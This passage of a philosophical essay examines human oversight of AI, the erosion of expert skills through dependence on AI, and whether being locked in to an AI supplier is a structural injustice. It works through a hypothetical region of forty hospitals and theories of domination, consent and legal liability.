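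*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training supervisors on cases the system gets wrong, and telling them at the moment of decision how confident the system is and what drove its answer. Supervisors should also know that they may override the system, and doing so should not harm their careers. A hospital can easily penalise overrides without noticing. If it ranks doctors by the number of scans they clear per hour, it puts those who stop to disagree at a disadvantage, whatever its oversight policy.

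Training can't fully replace practice. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) points out that people stay competent to oversee AI by doing the work that the AI now does for them. Overseeing AI and working without it therefore depend largely on the same skills, and a hospital whose doctors stop reading scans will gradually lose the ability to do either.

AI agents, which plan and carry out long series of actions, are harder to supervise than a system that reads one scan at a time. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that manages a research leader's correspondence and handles dozens of messages an hour. If the leader approves each reply, the agent saves her little time. If she only reviews the overall pattern afterwards, many small replies may already have added up to serious harm.

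Baum and colleagues propose doing much of the supervision before the agent starts. The supervisor sets out rules, limits, values and the conditions under which the agent must hand a matter back. The agent works within these instructions, and the supervisor then inspects the records and revises them for next time. This builds on Thomas Sheridan's account of automation, in which a supervisor plans, teaches, monitors, intervenes and learns. Monitoring is the hardest of these to keep up because attention drifts, so the supervisor has to put more of the work into planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards.

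The instructions have to cover things that people rarely spell out to each other. A human assistant learns through training and conversation that unpublished research is confidential, but an AI agent may not, and could reveal the results in a quick, polite and accurate reply. Baum and colleagues call such background plans and commitments "distal reasons" and argue that the supervisor must make them explicit in advance.

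On their view, a supervisor who had this earlier chance to take precautions must answer for what the agent does, even if not at fault. Buddeberg describes a similar obligation to give reasons to the people one's actions affect. A supervisor who approved something without understanding it would have little explanation to give them.

Supervising in advance still relies on human skill, because if an agent hands its hardest cases back to a person, somebody must be able to do them. Supervising each system well is also not enough to oversee a society's dependence on AI. In the forty hospitals, the training course could close even if every reading were correct and every supervisor alert. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) says that oversight requires organisations to designate particular people, train them and give them a place in the organisation. The hospitals could do all this for their own systems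 without anybody counting how many doctors in the region could still read a scan.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Early on, such a count looks unnecessary because nothing has gone wrong. David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change or stop it fairly easily, but they don't yet know which of its effects will be harmful. By the time they know, other industries, investments and habits have developed around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

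When the first few hospitals stopped training doctors, an agreement among the rest could have saved the training course. But at that point no patient had been harmed, and a manager asking for money to prevent a shortage could not have pointed to one. The danger was much easier to see after the thirtieth hospital withdrew, but by then the course had closed.

As people come to depend on AI, they can lose both control over its use and the evidence that their own skills have declined. Researchers measure skill loss by watching people work unaided. If every doctor in a country uses AI all the time, there is no unaided work to measure, and the health service could have trouble showing that doctors had lost any skills until the AI system failed.

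Collingridge thought people were too bad at predicting a technology's social effects for better forecasting to solve the problem, so he recommended decisions that people can easily correct and systems that make mistakes quick to discover. For AI, that might mean introducing a system in some hospitals first, or having people do part of the work without AI while the evidence comes in.

The dilemma is also only a tendency, and people can sometimes escape it. The Defense Department could still change supplier after Claude had spread through its systems, because rival developers had usable models to sell. The Polish study found a fall in unaided detection within three months. A health service that measured unaided work from the start might well learn about a problem while it still had experts to teach the others. But it would probably have to act on unclear results. An official who had read both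 the Polish study and the more reassuring Norwegian trial could reasonably hesitate to spend much on preventing a loss of skill.

### How much reversibility is worth buying

Keeping AI use reversible has drawbacks. If AI reads scans better than doctors do, every scan a doctor reads unaided for practice puts a patient at slightly greater risk. Doctors can avoid some of this risk by practising on old scans, or by writing down their own reading before they see the AI's, but both take time. An organisation that uses several suppliers has to test and certify several systems. It may also get less from each of them, because people often get the most out of a tool by building their work around it. According to Scientific American, the Pentagon staff most exposed to losing Claude were those who had built the most customised workflows and knew best how to use its strengths.

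Some options aren't worth keeping. Few haulage firms, for example, keep horses in case their lorries stop working. Keeping every use of AI reversible would be far too expensive, so any sensible duty needs a way to decide which uses to keep reversible.

The simplest way to decide whether to keep fallback capacity is to treat it as insurance. Suppose the hospitals' training course costs €2 million a year, the AI has a 2% chance each year of becoming unusable for a long period, and having trained doctors would then save the region €150 million. The course is worth 2% of €150 million, or €3 million a year, so the region should keep it. If the chance is only 1%, the course is worth €1.5 million a year and the region should close it. Nobody can estimate such a chance well enough to tell 1% from 2%, so the calculation is more useful for showing what people disagree about than for settling the disagreement.

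It does explain why the hospitals' own choices are a poor guide. At a 2% chance, each hospital's equal share of the benefit is €75,000 a year and its share of the cost is €50,000. Paying looks worthwhile to each hospital, but letting the others pay looks better still, so all forty might withdraw from an arrangement that was worth more to them than it cost.

Uncertainty can also be a reason to keep paying for a while. Suppose five more years of experience would show whether the region needs the course. Keeping it open for those years would cost €10 million, while restarting it after closure would cost €40 million. Leaving aside interest and any emergency in the meantime, keeping it open is worthwhile if the chance of needing it is above 25%. Economists call the benefit of being able to decide later "option value". It is largest when people expect to learn a lot soon and could not easily undo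 a mistake, and it shrinks if the promised evidence never arrives.

The region can also pay for partial protection. If it keeps all its doctors in practice, it can switch the AI off tomorrow. If it keeps only one small course with a few good teachers, it might need years to recover, but it would spend far less and could still return to working without AI. The small course may be the best value, since in Lambiotte's model the chance of a return depends on how quickly people can relearn. Whether to pay for more protection depends on what would happen to people during the wait. A wait of several years would be terrible for scans that decide who gets cancer treatment, but it would hardly matter for routine letters.

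The managers who decide may still spend too little on keeping AI use reversible. The training course takes money from this year's budget, and most of the harm from closing it would fall on patients some years later, when somebody else may be running the hospital.

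## When being locked in is an injustice

Managers who spend too little on fallback capacity may be taking an unwise risk without committing an injustice. People rely on many things they couldn't give up, and most of this dependence wrongs nobody. In Browne and McKeown's essay collection *What Is Structural Injustice?* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Wolff distinguishes structural harm, an unfortunate result of how a society works, from structural injustice, which requires an identifiable reason for calling the harm unjust. Patients who depend on an AI system need such a reason to claim that they have suffered an injustice rather than a misfortune.

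### Sandy's search for a flat

Iris Marion Young gave the most influential account of structural injustice. Lin and Chen (2022) apply it to biased medical AI in *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, quoting the definition from her last book. By that definition, an injustice is structural when the ordinary workings of a society leave many people constantly at risk of "domination or deprivation" while allowing others to dominate or giving them plenty of opportunities. By deprivation, Young means losing the means to develop and use one's capacities.

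Both halves of the definition matter. If the AI failed and nobody in the region, rich or poor, could get a scan read, that would be a disaster, but it would fit the definition poorly unless somebody else had gained from the arrangement. The case would fit better if the developer had gained the power to charge whatever it wanted, or if wealthy patients could travel to a region that still had trained doctors.

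In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, Young (2005) distinguishes structural injustice from an individual agent's wrongdoing and from a state's deliberately repressive policy. A developer that hid its system's failures from hospitals would be an individual wrongdoer. A government that made every hospital use one system so that it could spy on patients would be pursuing a repressive policy. Structural injustice can occur without either kind of wrong, because it can result from many people and institutions pursuing their own aims within accepted rules.

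Young's example, from her lecture *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (2003), is Sandy, an invented single mother of two. Sandy works as a sales clerk in a suburban shopping mall and spends more than three hours a day commuting by bus. A property company buys her building to convert it into condominiums, so she has to move. A letting agent goes out of his way to help her, but flats near her work are too expensive, and the wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. After two months she settles for a one-bedroom flat 45 minutes' drive from her job and puts her savings into a car. Then the landlord asks for three months' rent as a deposit, which is normal there. She can't pay it, so she and her children may soon be homeless.

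Everyone in the story follows the rules, including Sandy. Young argues that her trouble isn't bad luck either, as being struck by lightning would be. A city that leaves housing mostly to the market, with little non-profit building, will predictably have too few decent homes that people like Sandy can afford.

According to *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, a critical review of the book, Young accepted that Sandy's choices had contributed to her situation but thought them largely irrelevant to whether anyone should be so vulnerable. This responds to the objection that Sandy could have trained for a better job before having children. Similarly, one can think the forty hospitals were short-sighted and still think that nobody's cancer diagnosis should depend on one company's price list.

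The philosopher Jeffrey Reiman argued that Young had no theory of justice with which to tell injustice from misfortune, so Sandy might simply be an innocent person whom others ought to help. *State-Mediated Structural Injustice* (2025), on the Blog of the APA, offers one possible answer. It says that nobody should face such insecurity, particularly in an affluent society where others benefit from the practices that caused it. This helps, but people often benefit from one another's difficulties, so an argument about lock-in has to be more specific.

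### Three premises and the electricity grid

One such argument runs as follows:

1. Lock-in exposes people to domination or deprivation.
2. They did not consent to it in any meaningful way.
3. Society could have avoided it.

Therefore, lock-in is an injustice.

The first premise comes from Young's definition. The other two counter the objections that people chose their situation and that nobody could have prevented it.

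Dependence on electricity looks like a counterexample. A long blackout would kill people, nobody now alive consented to the grid, and earlier governments could have built a society that relied less on electricity. If these facts satisfy the premises, the argument implies that every country with a grid is unjust.

The argument still holds if we read "exposes" strictly. In a well-run system, people depend completely on electricity but face little systematic threat, because hospitals have generators, a regulator limits what suppliers can charge, and no supplier can cut off a household out of dislike for the owner. Where a company can disconnect poor families whenever it likes, the argument leads to a different conclusion, which seems right. The third premise also needs to be narrower. A society without electricity would be much worse for nearly everyone, so people can't complain about the grid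 merely because it was avoidable. They can complain if society could reasonably have protected them and didn't.

### One supplier or several

Whether a supplier dominates its customers depends on what it could do to them. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that a person is dominated in a choice when another agent has the power to interfere in it more or less at will. An agent interferes by removing an option, replacing it with a different one (usually by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Pettit's example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about politics but lets the worker speak freely at election time. The worker is still dominated, because speaking freely depends on the employer's permission.

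For Pettit, such power is a serious complaint when it affects basic liberties, the choices that are important for flourishing in a particular society. These vary with technology and culture. A company that can change at will the terms on which a whole region detects cancer has power over something important, whereas control over the filters in a photo app hardly matters. Pettit considers people adequately protected if they can look each other in the eye without good reason to fear or defer because of what the other could do to them.

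Suppose the hospitals buy their AI from a single developer, which can change its terms at will but has so far been generous. A doctor finds that the system misses a certain kind of tumour. Her hospital asks her not to publish, in case the developer takes offence and raises its price. The developer has threatened nobody, but the hospital is deferring to the developer's power, even though this is bad for its patients. The first premise holds here. It might not hold if the contract fixed the price for ten years, or if a regulator had to approve any change. The hospitals would be just as dependent, but the developer could no longer do as it liked.

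If the hospitals can switch overnight between several suppliers, no company can exploit them on its own, because they would leave. The companies could still raise prices together. But if the possibility of others acting together against you counted as domination, everyone would be dominated all the time, and complaining about it would be pointless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) calls this the problem of "cheap domination". One solution it describes is to count only groups that have already worked out how to act together, or are about to. Students could in theory drive a professor out of the classroom, but normally none of them can expect the rest to join in. Diners in a smart restaurant, however, can count on one another and the staff to eject a homeless man who comes in to use the toilet. By this standard, suppliers of AI that compete with each other don't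 dominate the hospitals, but suppliers that reliably match each other's price rises may.

Nineteenth-century American labour reformers worried that a worker who could leave any particular employer still had to find another, because a few people owned the land and tools. *Capitalism, Class Conflict, and Domination* goes further, arguing that capitalists dominate workers even when a basic income would let the workers stop working. Hospitals that have lost their expert doctors must likewise buy AI services from some supplier. The comparison seems weak as long as hospitals can switch quickly, since a supplier can't give its customers orders as an employer can give orders to staff. But if all the suppliers had built their products on the same model and it failed, the hospitals would lose every service at once. They would be deprived without being dominated, and competition between suppliers would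 not protect them.

### Consent, and children who had no say

The contracts that hospitals signed don't defeat the second premise. Each hospital agreed to buy scan readings, but it didn't agree to the closure of the training course, which it expected other hospitals to keep going. Patients signed nothing. Meaningful consent would require at least that people knew what they were giving up and had a bearable alternative, and that alternative was gone by the time anyone noticed the shortage of doctors.

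As the electricity case shows, a lack of consent does little by itself to prove that being locked in is unjust. Consent does not fully settle the question either. If domination lies in the power that someone else holds, agreeing to that power does not reduce it, although it weakens the complaint of the person who agreed.

If a whole generation, fully informed, votes unanimously to close every training course and rely on AI, it has chosen its lock-in, but its children inherit that lock-in without a vote. The parents' consent can't weaken the children's complaint. Children have no say over their native language or the road network either, so having no say can't be enough to wrong them, and what they inherit matters more. Parents may have done their children a favour if they leave them a useful system, several competing suppliers and a small teaching course. But if they leave one supplier with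 unlimited power over its terms, they have subjected their children to domination that the children never accepted.

*What's Unjust About Structural Injustice?* (Estlund, 2020) describes "legacy wrongs", which people suffer now because of what others did long ago. If a builder ignores the building code and the building collapses decades later, the builder has wronged the people inside, even if the builder is dead. A generation that recklessly gave up the means its children would need to stop using AI might wrong them in the same way. This explanation wouldn't cover parents who took every reasonable care and were unlucky.

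### Wrongs without wrongdoers

The third premise still faces what Estlund calls the culprit problem, which is how something can be wrong if nobody did anything wrong. If an epidemic had killed every doctor who could teach scan-reading, the forty hospitals would be just as dependent on the same developer, at the same prices, but at first nobody would have grounds for resentment. Estlund makes this point with a hurricane, which could leave a city as short of housing as the one Sandy lives in. He argues that a social structure can't be a wrong simply because of its shape if a natural disaster could have produced the same shape.

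Estlund therefore searches further for people at fault. People can be at fault for failing to act, for carelessness, or for things they did long ago, and he thinks Young stopped looking too early. She cleared Sandy's landlord and letting agent but said little about past lawmakers and lobbyists. In the case of the forty hospitals, the search would include what the health ministry was doing. Estlund doesn't claim that such a search will always find someone at fault, and he leaves open whether there can be an injustice without any individual wrong.

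Collins, in *Rage Against the Machine*, replies that people can justifiably resent the structure itself. In her view, a social structure is an object made up of people in related roles, as a machine is made up of parts, and it survives when new people fill those roles. If a hospital manager who stopped the training had resigned instead, the successor would have faced the same budget and probably stopped it too. Resenting such a structure can serve some of the same purposes as blame, such as protesting or showing commitment to a moral norm. Collins can still say that a hurricane deserves no resentment, because it isn't made up of people in roles.

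Her answer is most useful for lock-in that no one was to blame for. How common that is depends on how much people could have known and done, and Maeve McKeown classifies cases on that basis.

### Pure, avoidable and deliberate

McKeown divides structural injustice into three types:

- It is pure when nobody intended or could foresee it and no agent is able to remedy it.
- It is avoidable when people could foresee it and some agents could remedy it but fail to.
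- It is deliberate when powerful agents could remedy it but keep it going because they benefit.

McKeown classes Sandy's housing problem as an avoidable structural injustice, whereas Young thought nobody in particular was at fault. Landlords could charge less, and governments could do a great deal. McKeown cites a legal aid programme in the South Bronx that prevented eviction in 86% of its cases between 2005 and 2008. Her example of deliberate structural injustice is sweatshop labour, which big clothing companies perpetuate by lobbying and by setting weak standards for themselves. She doubts that any purely structural injustice exists. Climate change might qualify, because stopping it may require a different economic system, but she thinks powerful states and companies could do much more even there.

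Pure structural injustice fits awkwardly into the three-premise argument, because it is hard to say that society could have avoided a lock-in that nobody could foresee or remedy. We could call such a lock-in a misfortune rather than an injustice. Or we could read the third premise more generously, so that it requires only that people acting together could have arranged things differently, even if no single agent could. Eleven hospitals together could have saved the training course, though none could have saved it alone. The generous reading keeps pure cases within the argument but makes the conclusion milder, because people have much less to reproach each other with when nobody could see the injustice coming.

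Young wrote that it is usually impossible to trace which agent's act caused which part of the outcome. Jude Browne is stricter and treats this untraceability as the defining feature of structural injustice. She imagines Rosa, who rents a house in the London suburbs because she needs to commute to work. Rosa takes part in a housing market in which others become homeless, but nobody could trace a particular person's homelessness to her decision, and Browne thinks she has done nothing wrong. The forty hospitals don't fit this definition well, because we know which of them withdrew and when. In a real health service, thousands of managers, students and software buyers might each have contributed a little, and nobody could reconstruct how.

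Browne thinks harm that can't be traced to particular activities can later become traceable. Fifty years ago, people couldn't have known how their ordinary activities were changing the climate. Science has since connected some of those activities to the damage, and moral expectations and laws can follow. At that point, Browne would say the injustice has become an ordinary matter of fault, whereas McKeown would say it is still structural but now avoidable. They agree that new knowledge changes what people can fairly hold against one another.

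Himmelreich and Lim, in *AI and Structural Injustice*, describe a case in which this could happen with AI. Hospitals used an algorithm to choose patients for extra care, ranking them by expected medical costs. It predicted costs accurately, but the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how much care Black patients needed, without anyone having to intend it. After researchers published the finding in 2019, a hospital that read it and kept using the algorithm could no longer claim it didn't know about the problem.

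The forty hospitals could pass through all three of McKeown's types. At first, no one knows how many hospitals the course needs or that managers elsewhere are making the same cut, and no public body has the money or authority to step in. Then the government gives the health ministry a training budget, and a researcher publishes a warning while 15 hospitals are still taking part. The coming lock-in is now avoidable, but the ministry reads the warning and does nothing. The developer also reads it, offers a discount to any hospital that leaves the course, and lobbies against a rule requiring doctors to practise unaided. The injustice is now deliberate, because the developer is maintaining the hospitals' dependence for profit. If it had only raised its price after the course closed, it would have exploited the lock-in without necessarily maintaining it.

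Publishing a warning has this effect only if the evidence is good enough to act on and somebody with the power to act sees it. The Polish colonoscopy study might not make a nationwide loss of skill foreseeable, since a Norwegian trial points the other way. Browne also notes that causes can become harder to trace, for example when people transfer tasks to neural networks whose decisions they can't follow.

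A warning can even strengthen the developer. On Pettit's account, an agent can't dominate people unless it knows it is able to interfere with them, though they can be dominated without knowing it. By reading a report that shows no hospital can leave, the developer might therefore learn how much power it has. That is a reason to send the report to someone who can limit that power, perhaps before publishing it.

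### If the supplier is kind

Suppose that the developer never abuses its position. Its price is fair, its system finds more tumours than the doctors did, and every patient is better off. On one view, this dependence wrongs nobody, because a wrong needs a victim and nobody here has suffered a loss. The developer might behave worse in future, but that is a risk to insure against, like fire, and a good deal isn't unjust just because it might end.

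Pettit would answer that the patients are in the same position as the worker with the indulgent employer. He belongs to the republican tradition, whose central insight, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is perhaps that people need protection even if those with power over them currently have no wish to interfere. A slave whose owner is kind, or too lazy to give orders, is still a slave. *Friendly AI will still be our master* applies this idea to a superintelligent AI that treats humanity well, and compares people under its care to the pets of kind owners.

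The philosopher Morgan Luck disagrees, saying in Charles Sturt University's *Super-AI* that such an AI would not leave us less free "providing our freedom is reduced by the right kind of agent", meaning one that would give us as much freedom as possible and interfere only for the right reasons. Niko Kolodny, whose theory Pettit discusses, offers another argument for the opposing view. He thinks the more obvious evil is subordination, or ranking below another person in a social hierarchy. He holds that ranking an individual below a collective body would be a category mistake, so a patient who depends on a company isn't its inferior in this sense. Kolodny accepts that being subject to an alien power can be objectionable, but he finds that complaint less striking.

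The two sides disagree only when the developer is certain to treat patients well and nothing but its good character ensures this. An ordinary developer can change its owners, its managers or its mind, and patients would have no protection if it did, so even someone who cares only about expected harm has a reason to object. If a law prevents the developer from abusing its position, its power is no longer unchecked, and Pettit has much less to object to. Where the two sides do disagree, Pettit's view seems right in one respect, because the hospital that kept quiet about the missed tumours had a reason to do so even with a generous supplier.

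Still, this wrong may be small compared with the benefit of finding more cancers. A health service could accept that the arrangement is unjust, keep using the system, and try to bring the developer's power under control.

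## The liability model: can anyone be blamed or made to pay?

On Young's account of the liability model, an agent is responsible for a harm if its action was causally connected to the harm, it acted voluntarily, and it knew enough about the situation. A company or hospital can also be liable if we can treat it as a single agent. An agent that can show it was compelled or excusably ignorant is less responsible, or not responsible at all. Strict liability does not require fault. If one person's property accidentally damages another's, the owner may have to pay even if they did not intend the damage and could not control it.

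According to the argument that nobody is liable for unchosen lock-in, none of these conditions is met. No single hospital caused the training course to close, because the course would have closed whatever that hospital did. The managers did not leave freely, because they were under pressure from their budgets and competitors. They did not know what would follow, because they could not see what managers elsewhere were planning. And they broke no rule, because cutting a training budget is a normal management decision.

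The argument succeeds if every party has a good excuse, even if the excuses differ. The hospitals might say that they made no difference, the developer that it was only competing, and the health ministry that nobody had warned it. Finding one party without a good excuse would defeat the argument. Strict liability makes this easier because pressure and ignorance are no defence, but it still requires that the party caused the harm.

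### Many hands, and machines that nobody controls

Such a party is hard to find when many people took part. The political theorist Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. Thompson rejected the two usual answers, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the organisation as a whole. He preferred to ask what each official had caused and done willingly, and then to examine each official's excuses.

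The officials he had in mind at least worked for the same government, whereas the forty hospitals have no common superior to take the blame. Responsibility is also divided within each hospital, since a finance director, a head of radiology and a board may all have had a part in the decision to stop training.

Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, suggests describing the outcome more narrowly. We may be able to identify who skipped the usual safety precautions when drilling an oil well, even if we can't say who caused the environmental damage from a huge spill. Likewise, somebody at the ministry may have cancelled the annual count of doctors who could read scans unaided, even though nobody in particular made the region dependent on AI. Thompson criticises the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for refusing to name individuals and blaming such things as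 a "failure of imagination". Reformers reading its report could not tell which jobs to redesign. He concedes that the harm can be greater than all the individual faults put together.

The problem of many hands is different from the "responsibility gap" that some philosophers think AI creates. Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) argues that it is fair to hold people responsible for a machine only if they have enough control over it. Normally the operator is responsible if the machine works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it has a flaw. But a machine that keeps learning after its sale may do things that neither could predict. One of his examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting. Matthias thinks nobody can justly be held responsible for the delay.

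Suppose the AI in the forty hospitals reads every scan exactly as its developer predicted. Then there is no responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described, but the course still closes, and it is still hard to say who closed it. Now suppose one hospital buys a system that keeps learning and begins to miss tumours in a way nobody could have foreseen. That might be a responsibility gap, but only two organisations were involved.

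Recent papers often conflate the problem of many hands with the responsibility gap. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) presents many hands as another way to conceptualise the gap. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) uses "responsibility gap" for a case without any machine, in which two factories each hold enough pollutant to kill a river's fish. Neither factory could have guaranteed the fish's survival by not polluting the river, because the other might still have done so.

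Scholars also disagree about whether learning machines create a gap at all. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) contrasts "fatalists", who think it cannot be closed, with "deflationists", who think existing institutions can cope. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, comes close to denying that there is one. People choose what every machine-learning system is trained to achieve, what data it learns from and where it is used, so Hilbert thinks we can trace even a surprising output back to human decisions. The dispute matters little for lock-in, because the decisions that closed off the alternatives were ordinary human ones about budgets, staff and prices.

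### Did any hospital close the course?

Lawyers usually begin with the but-for test, under which an act caused an outcome only if the outcome would not have happened without it. By this test, no single hospital's decision was a cause of the closure, because the other 39 would have closed the course anyway. But nothing besides these decisions closed the course, so something must be wrong with the test.

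Young makes a version of this test a condition of liability and argues that many people who contribute to structural injustice fail it. Christian Barry and Luara Ferracioli reply in *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice* that nobody has to accept this condition, and that law and legal theory widely reject it. In one of their examples, Alice and Helen each light a fire big enough to burn down Tony's house, and the fires join. Each woman is liable even though the other's fire alone would have burned the house down.

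American courts have long accepted this. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Judicial Opinions* (2022) describes a case in which a railway company was held liable for fire damage, all of which another fire would have caused anyway. Open Casebook's *Causation* explains that courts relax the test in such cases because otherwise nobody would be liable when more people were negligent than it took to cause the harm. That reasoning assumes the people involved were negligent, and whether the hospitals were is still an open question.

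The hospitals also differ from the fires because no hospital could have closed the course by itself. A closer match is an example in *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance UK Ltd*, a 2021 UK Supreme Court judgment, in which 20 people push a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough. No single push was necessary or sufficient, yet the judges thought it absurd to conclude that none of them was a cause. The judges also mention company directors who vote unanimously to sell a dangerous product when a majority would have been enough.

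The case was about insurance for businesses that lost money during the Covid-19 restrictions. Many of their policies covered disease only within a certain distance, often 25 miles. The insurers argued that the government would have imposed the restrictions anyway because of cases elsewhere. The court rejected this, treating every case of the disease as a cause of the restrictions. The insurers' argument has the same form as a hospital's claim that the other 39 hospitals would have closed the course without it.

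Barry and Ferracioli suggest the NESS test as one replacement. NESS stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, an act is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the outcome. Here the outcome is that the region has no course today. If any 30 hospitals stay out, that is enough to produce this outcome, because at most ten are left and the course cannot run. Each of the 30 is necessary to the set, because the other 29 staying out would not be enough, as 11 hospitals could still take part. Every hospital belongs to some such set of 30, so all forty are causes.

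Whether the last ten hospitals count as causes depends on which outcome is being explained. They withdrew after the course had closed, so they cannot have caused the closure, but they are among the causes of the course staying closed.

### Liable to do what?

Young worries that finding one party liable excuses the others. Barry and Ferracioli answer that nothing in the liability model requires this. If a factory owner injures workers by running a dangerous factory, and clothing companies push the owner to keep costs down, the owner and the companies both have reason to remedy the harm. In the same way, a ruling against the developer would not clear the ministry.

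They also separate what someone is liable to from the grounds for making them liable. A person can be liable to blame or punishment, or liable to pay compensation or help fix the problem. Fault is one possible ground for any of these, but need not be the only one. They think Young often argues against blaming ordinary people when the real question is whether they must bear some of the burdens of reform.

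Barry and Ferracioli would hold people liable for such costs if they play a causal role in keeping unjust rules in place, can find out about reforms that would help, and can act without great sacrifice. Anyone who doesn't meet all three conditions is excused, which they think most people will find reasonable. Under these conditions, a hospital that knew how to save the course and could afford its share would have to contribute.

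This seems a good answer to the claim that the liability model cannot handle many contributors. But the liability they defend is mostly a liability to help with reform, which Young also wanted people to do. Their argument is far from showing that a patient could identify who was to blame or make anyone pay.

### When almost everybody is a cause

If the forty hospitals are causes, so are many people, including doctors who retired without training a successor, students who chose another specialty, and voters who wanted lower health spending. We can usually describe a set of conditions that would produce the outcome only if a given tiny contribution were included. Richard Wright, a legal scholar known for developing the NESS test, accepts that such contributions are causes. In a passage that the UK Supreme Court quotes, he imagines a million people each adding a teaspoon of water to a flood.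 If no teaspoon contributed, he says, the flood would be a miracle without a cause. He thinks we hesitate to call one teaspoon a cause because we don't think the person who poured it should be liable, which is a separate judgement.

The court disagreed with him in part. It held that whether one of very many events counts as a cause depends on why we are asking, and that in an insurance case it depends on what risks the insurer agreed to cover. On either view, somebody still has to decide which of the many contributors should answer for the outcome. Barry and Ferracioli complain that Young never says exactly what it means to contribute to an injustice. Their own proposal has a similar problem, because they list several accounts of contribution that would pick out different people and don't choose between them.

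Wright (2001) discusses narrowing the list of potentially responsible parties by asking only whether the wrongful part of someone's conduct contributed to the harm. This test would exclude the retiring doctors and the students, because they did nothing wrong. It might also exclude the hospitals, depending on how good their excuses are.

Another approach is to grade responsibility by what each party intended and could foresee. Hilbert compares AI developers to makers of dice. Someone who makes a die that always shows the same face knows exactly what will happen, while the maker of a fair die has chosen only the range of results and is responsible for a harmful one to the extent that it was foreseeable. The law already grades fault in this way, from purpose through knowledge and recklessness to negligence.

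The parties to the lock-in are far apart on that scale. A developer that pays hospitals to leave the course, so that they have to buy its system, acts with purpose. A hospital that leaves after hearing that one more withdrawal will close the course acts with knowledge. The first hospital to leave, with 39 others still paying, may not even have been negligent, but the NESS test does not distinguish it from the thirtieth.

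Liability requires influence as well as foresight. A medical student may see the shortage coming but be unable to stop it, while a minister with a training budget could stop it but may not have been told. The strongest candidates for liability are those who could both foresee the lock-in and change its course, usually the ministry, the developer, and any hospital that other hospitals copy.

Grading liability by how careless each hospital was makes it fairer, but may leave much of the loss uncovered. If a court found each of the 40 hospitals only slightly careless and ordered it to pay €100,000, the payments would total €4 million. Restarting the course would take €40 million, so someone else would have to pay the rest.

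### Which excuses survive the warnings?

In 2022 a hospital manager could truthfully say that nobody had measured a loss of skill among doctors who used AI. The Polish colonoscopy study and *Gradual Disempowerment* weakened that excuse in 2025, and the models by Lambiotte and by Park and colleagues weakened it further in 2026. But the Norwegian trial, also from 2026, was more reassuring.

Thompson argues that executives do not have to foresee exactly what particular subordinates will do, because some kinds of failure are so common in organisations that any competent official should expect them and take precautions. By the same standard, a manager needed only to realise that hospitals with similar budgets would be tempted by the same saving, not to know which ones would leave the course.

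Mixed evidence can excuse a manager who does not spend millions to prevent a loss of skill, but it is a poor excuse for not checking whether there is a loss. A hospital could have a few doctors read old scans without AI once a year, which would cost little and pose no risk to patients. So many hospitals can still fairly say they don't know how serious the loss is, but only if they have tried to find out. Ministries and developers have less claim to this excuse because they employ people to follow such research, while most patients have as much claim to it as they ever had.

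Competitive pressure is a better excuse, and the warnings hardly weaken it, because knowing about a trap doesn't make it easier to leave. Young describes small clothing manufacturers close to insolvency who say that paying better wages would put them out of business, and some of them are probably right. A hospital's share of the training course is €50,000 a year, which is unlikely to ruin it. It could argue more convincingly that the money would achieve nothing unless ten others also paid.

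That may excuse a hospital for leaving, but not for failing to warn the other hospitals and the ministry that the course was in danger, which would have taken almost no effort. Some responsibility may also fall on whoever could relieve the pressure on everyone. Young says that governments can enforce labour standards so that decent employers need not fear being undersold, and that governments in the United States have no excuse for failing to do so. She is more forgiving of poor countries that compete for investment. A small country that fears losing its only AI supplier might deserve some of the same sympathy.

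Developers make this plea too. Hilbert quotes companies as saying that they must release systems to learn how they behave, and that a developer who paused for safety would be overtaken. He does not accept this as an excuse, and argues that companies that test their systems on the public take on a stronger duty to watch for harm afterwards and to compensate people quickly.

The remaining excuse is that everyone was doing it. Young explains that this excuse is so effective under the liability model because we normally blame people for departures, such as a theft or an oil spill, from a background we consider acceptable, so we hardly notice people who do what is usual. But in a structural injustice, some of the usual behaviour is itself the problem.

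But courts do not always accept custom as a defence. In the T.J. Hooper case of 1932, a US appeals court held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather forecasts. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court said that a whole industry can lag behind what is reasonable. Barry and Ferracioli similarly argue that people who upheld rules permitting or requiring racial discrimination wronged others, even though the rules were widely accepted.

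A hospital that cut its training in 2022 because other good hospitals had done so had some reason to trust them. It would have less reason now that researchers have published evidence against such cuts, though reasonable people can still disagree about it. The parties with the weakest excuses are a ministry that read a specific warning, had the money to act and did nothing, and a developer that worked to make hospitals dependent. Most of the hospitals deserve milder blame, for not checking and for not speaking up. So it is false that nobody can ever be blamed for unchosen lock-in, but it could be close to the truth in a region where nobody received a warning or encouraged the dependence.

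### What courts could make people pay

American courts have recently become more willing to hold technology companies liable. Hilbert discusses four cases, including one in which a jury awarded damages against Meta and Google and found that they had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud". The claims concerned design choices such as features that maximise the time people spend on a platform. This is perhaps as close as the courts have come to lock-in, because the complaint is partly that the design makes the product hard to stop using. But the claimant was a particular person with a personal injury, whereas a region that has lost its training course has suffered a less definite harm that can't be traced to a single event.

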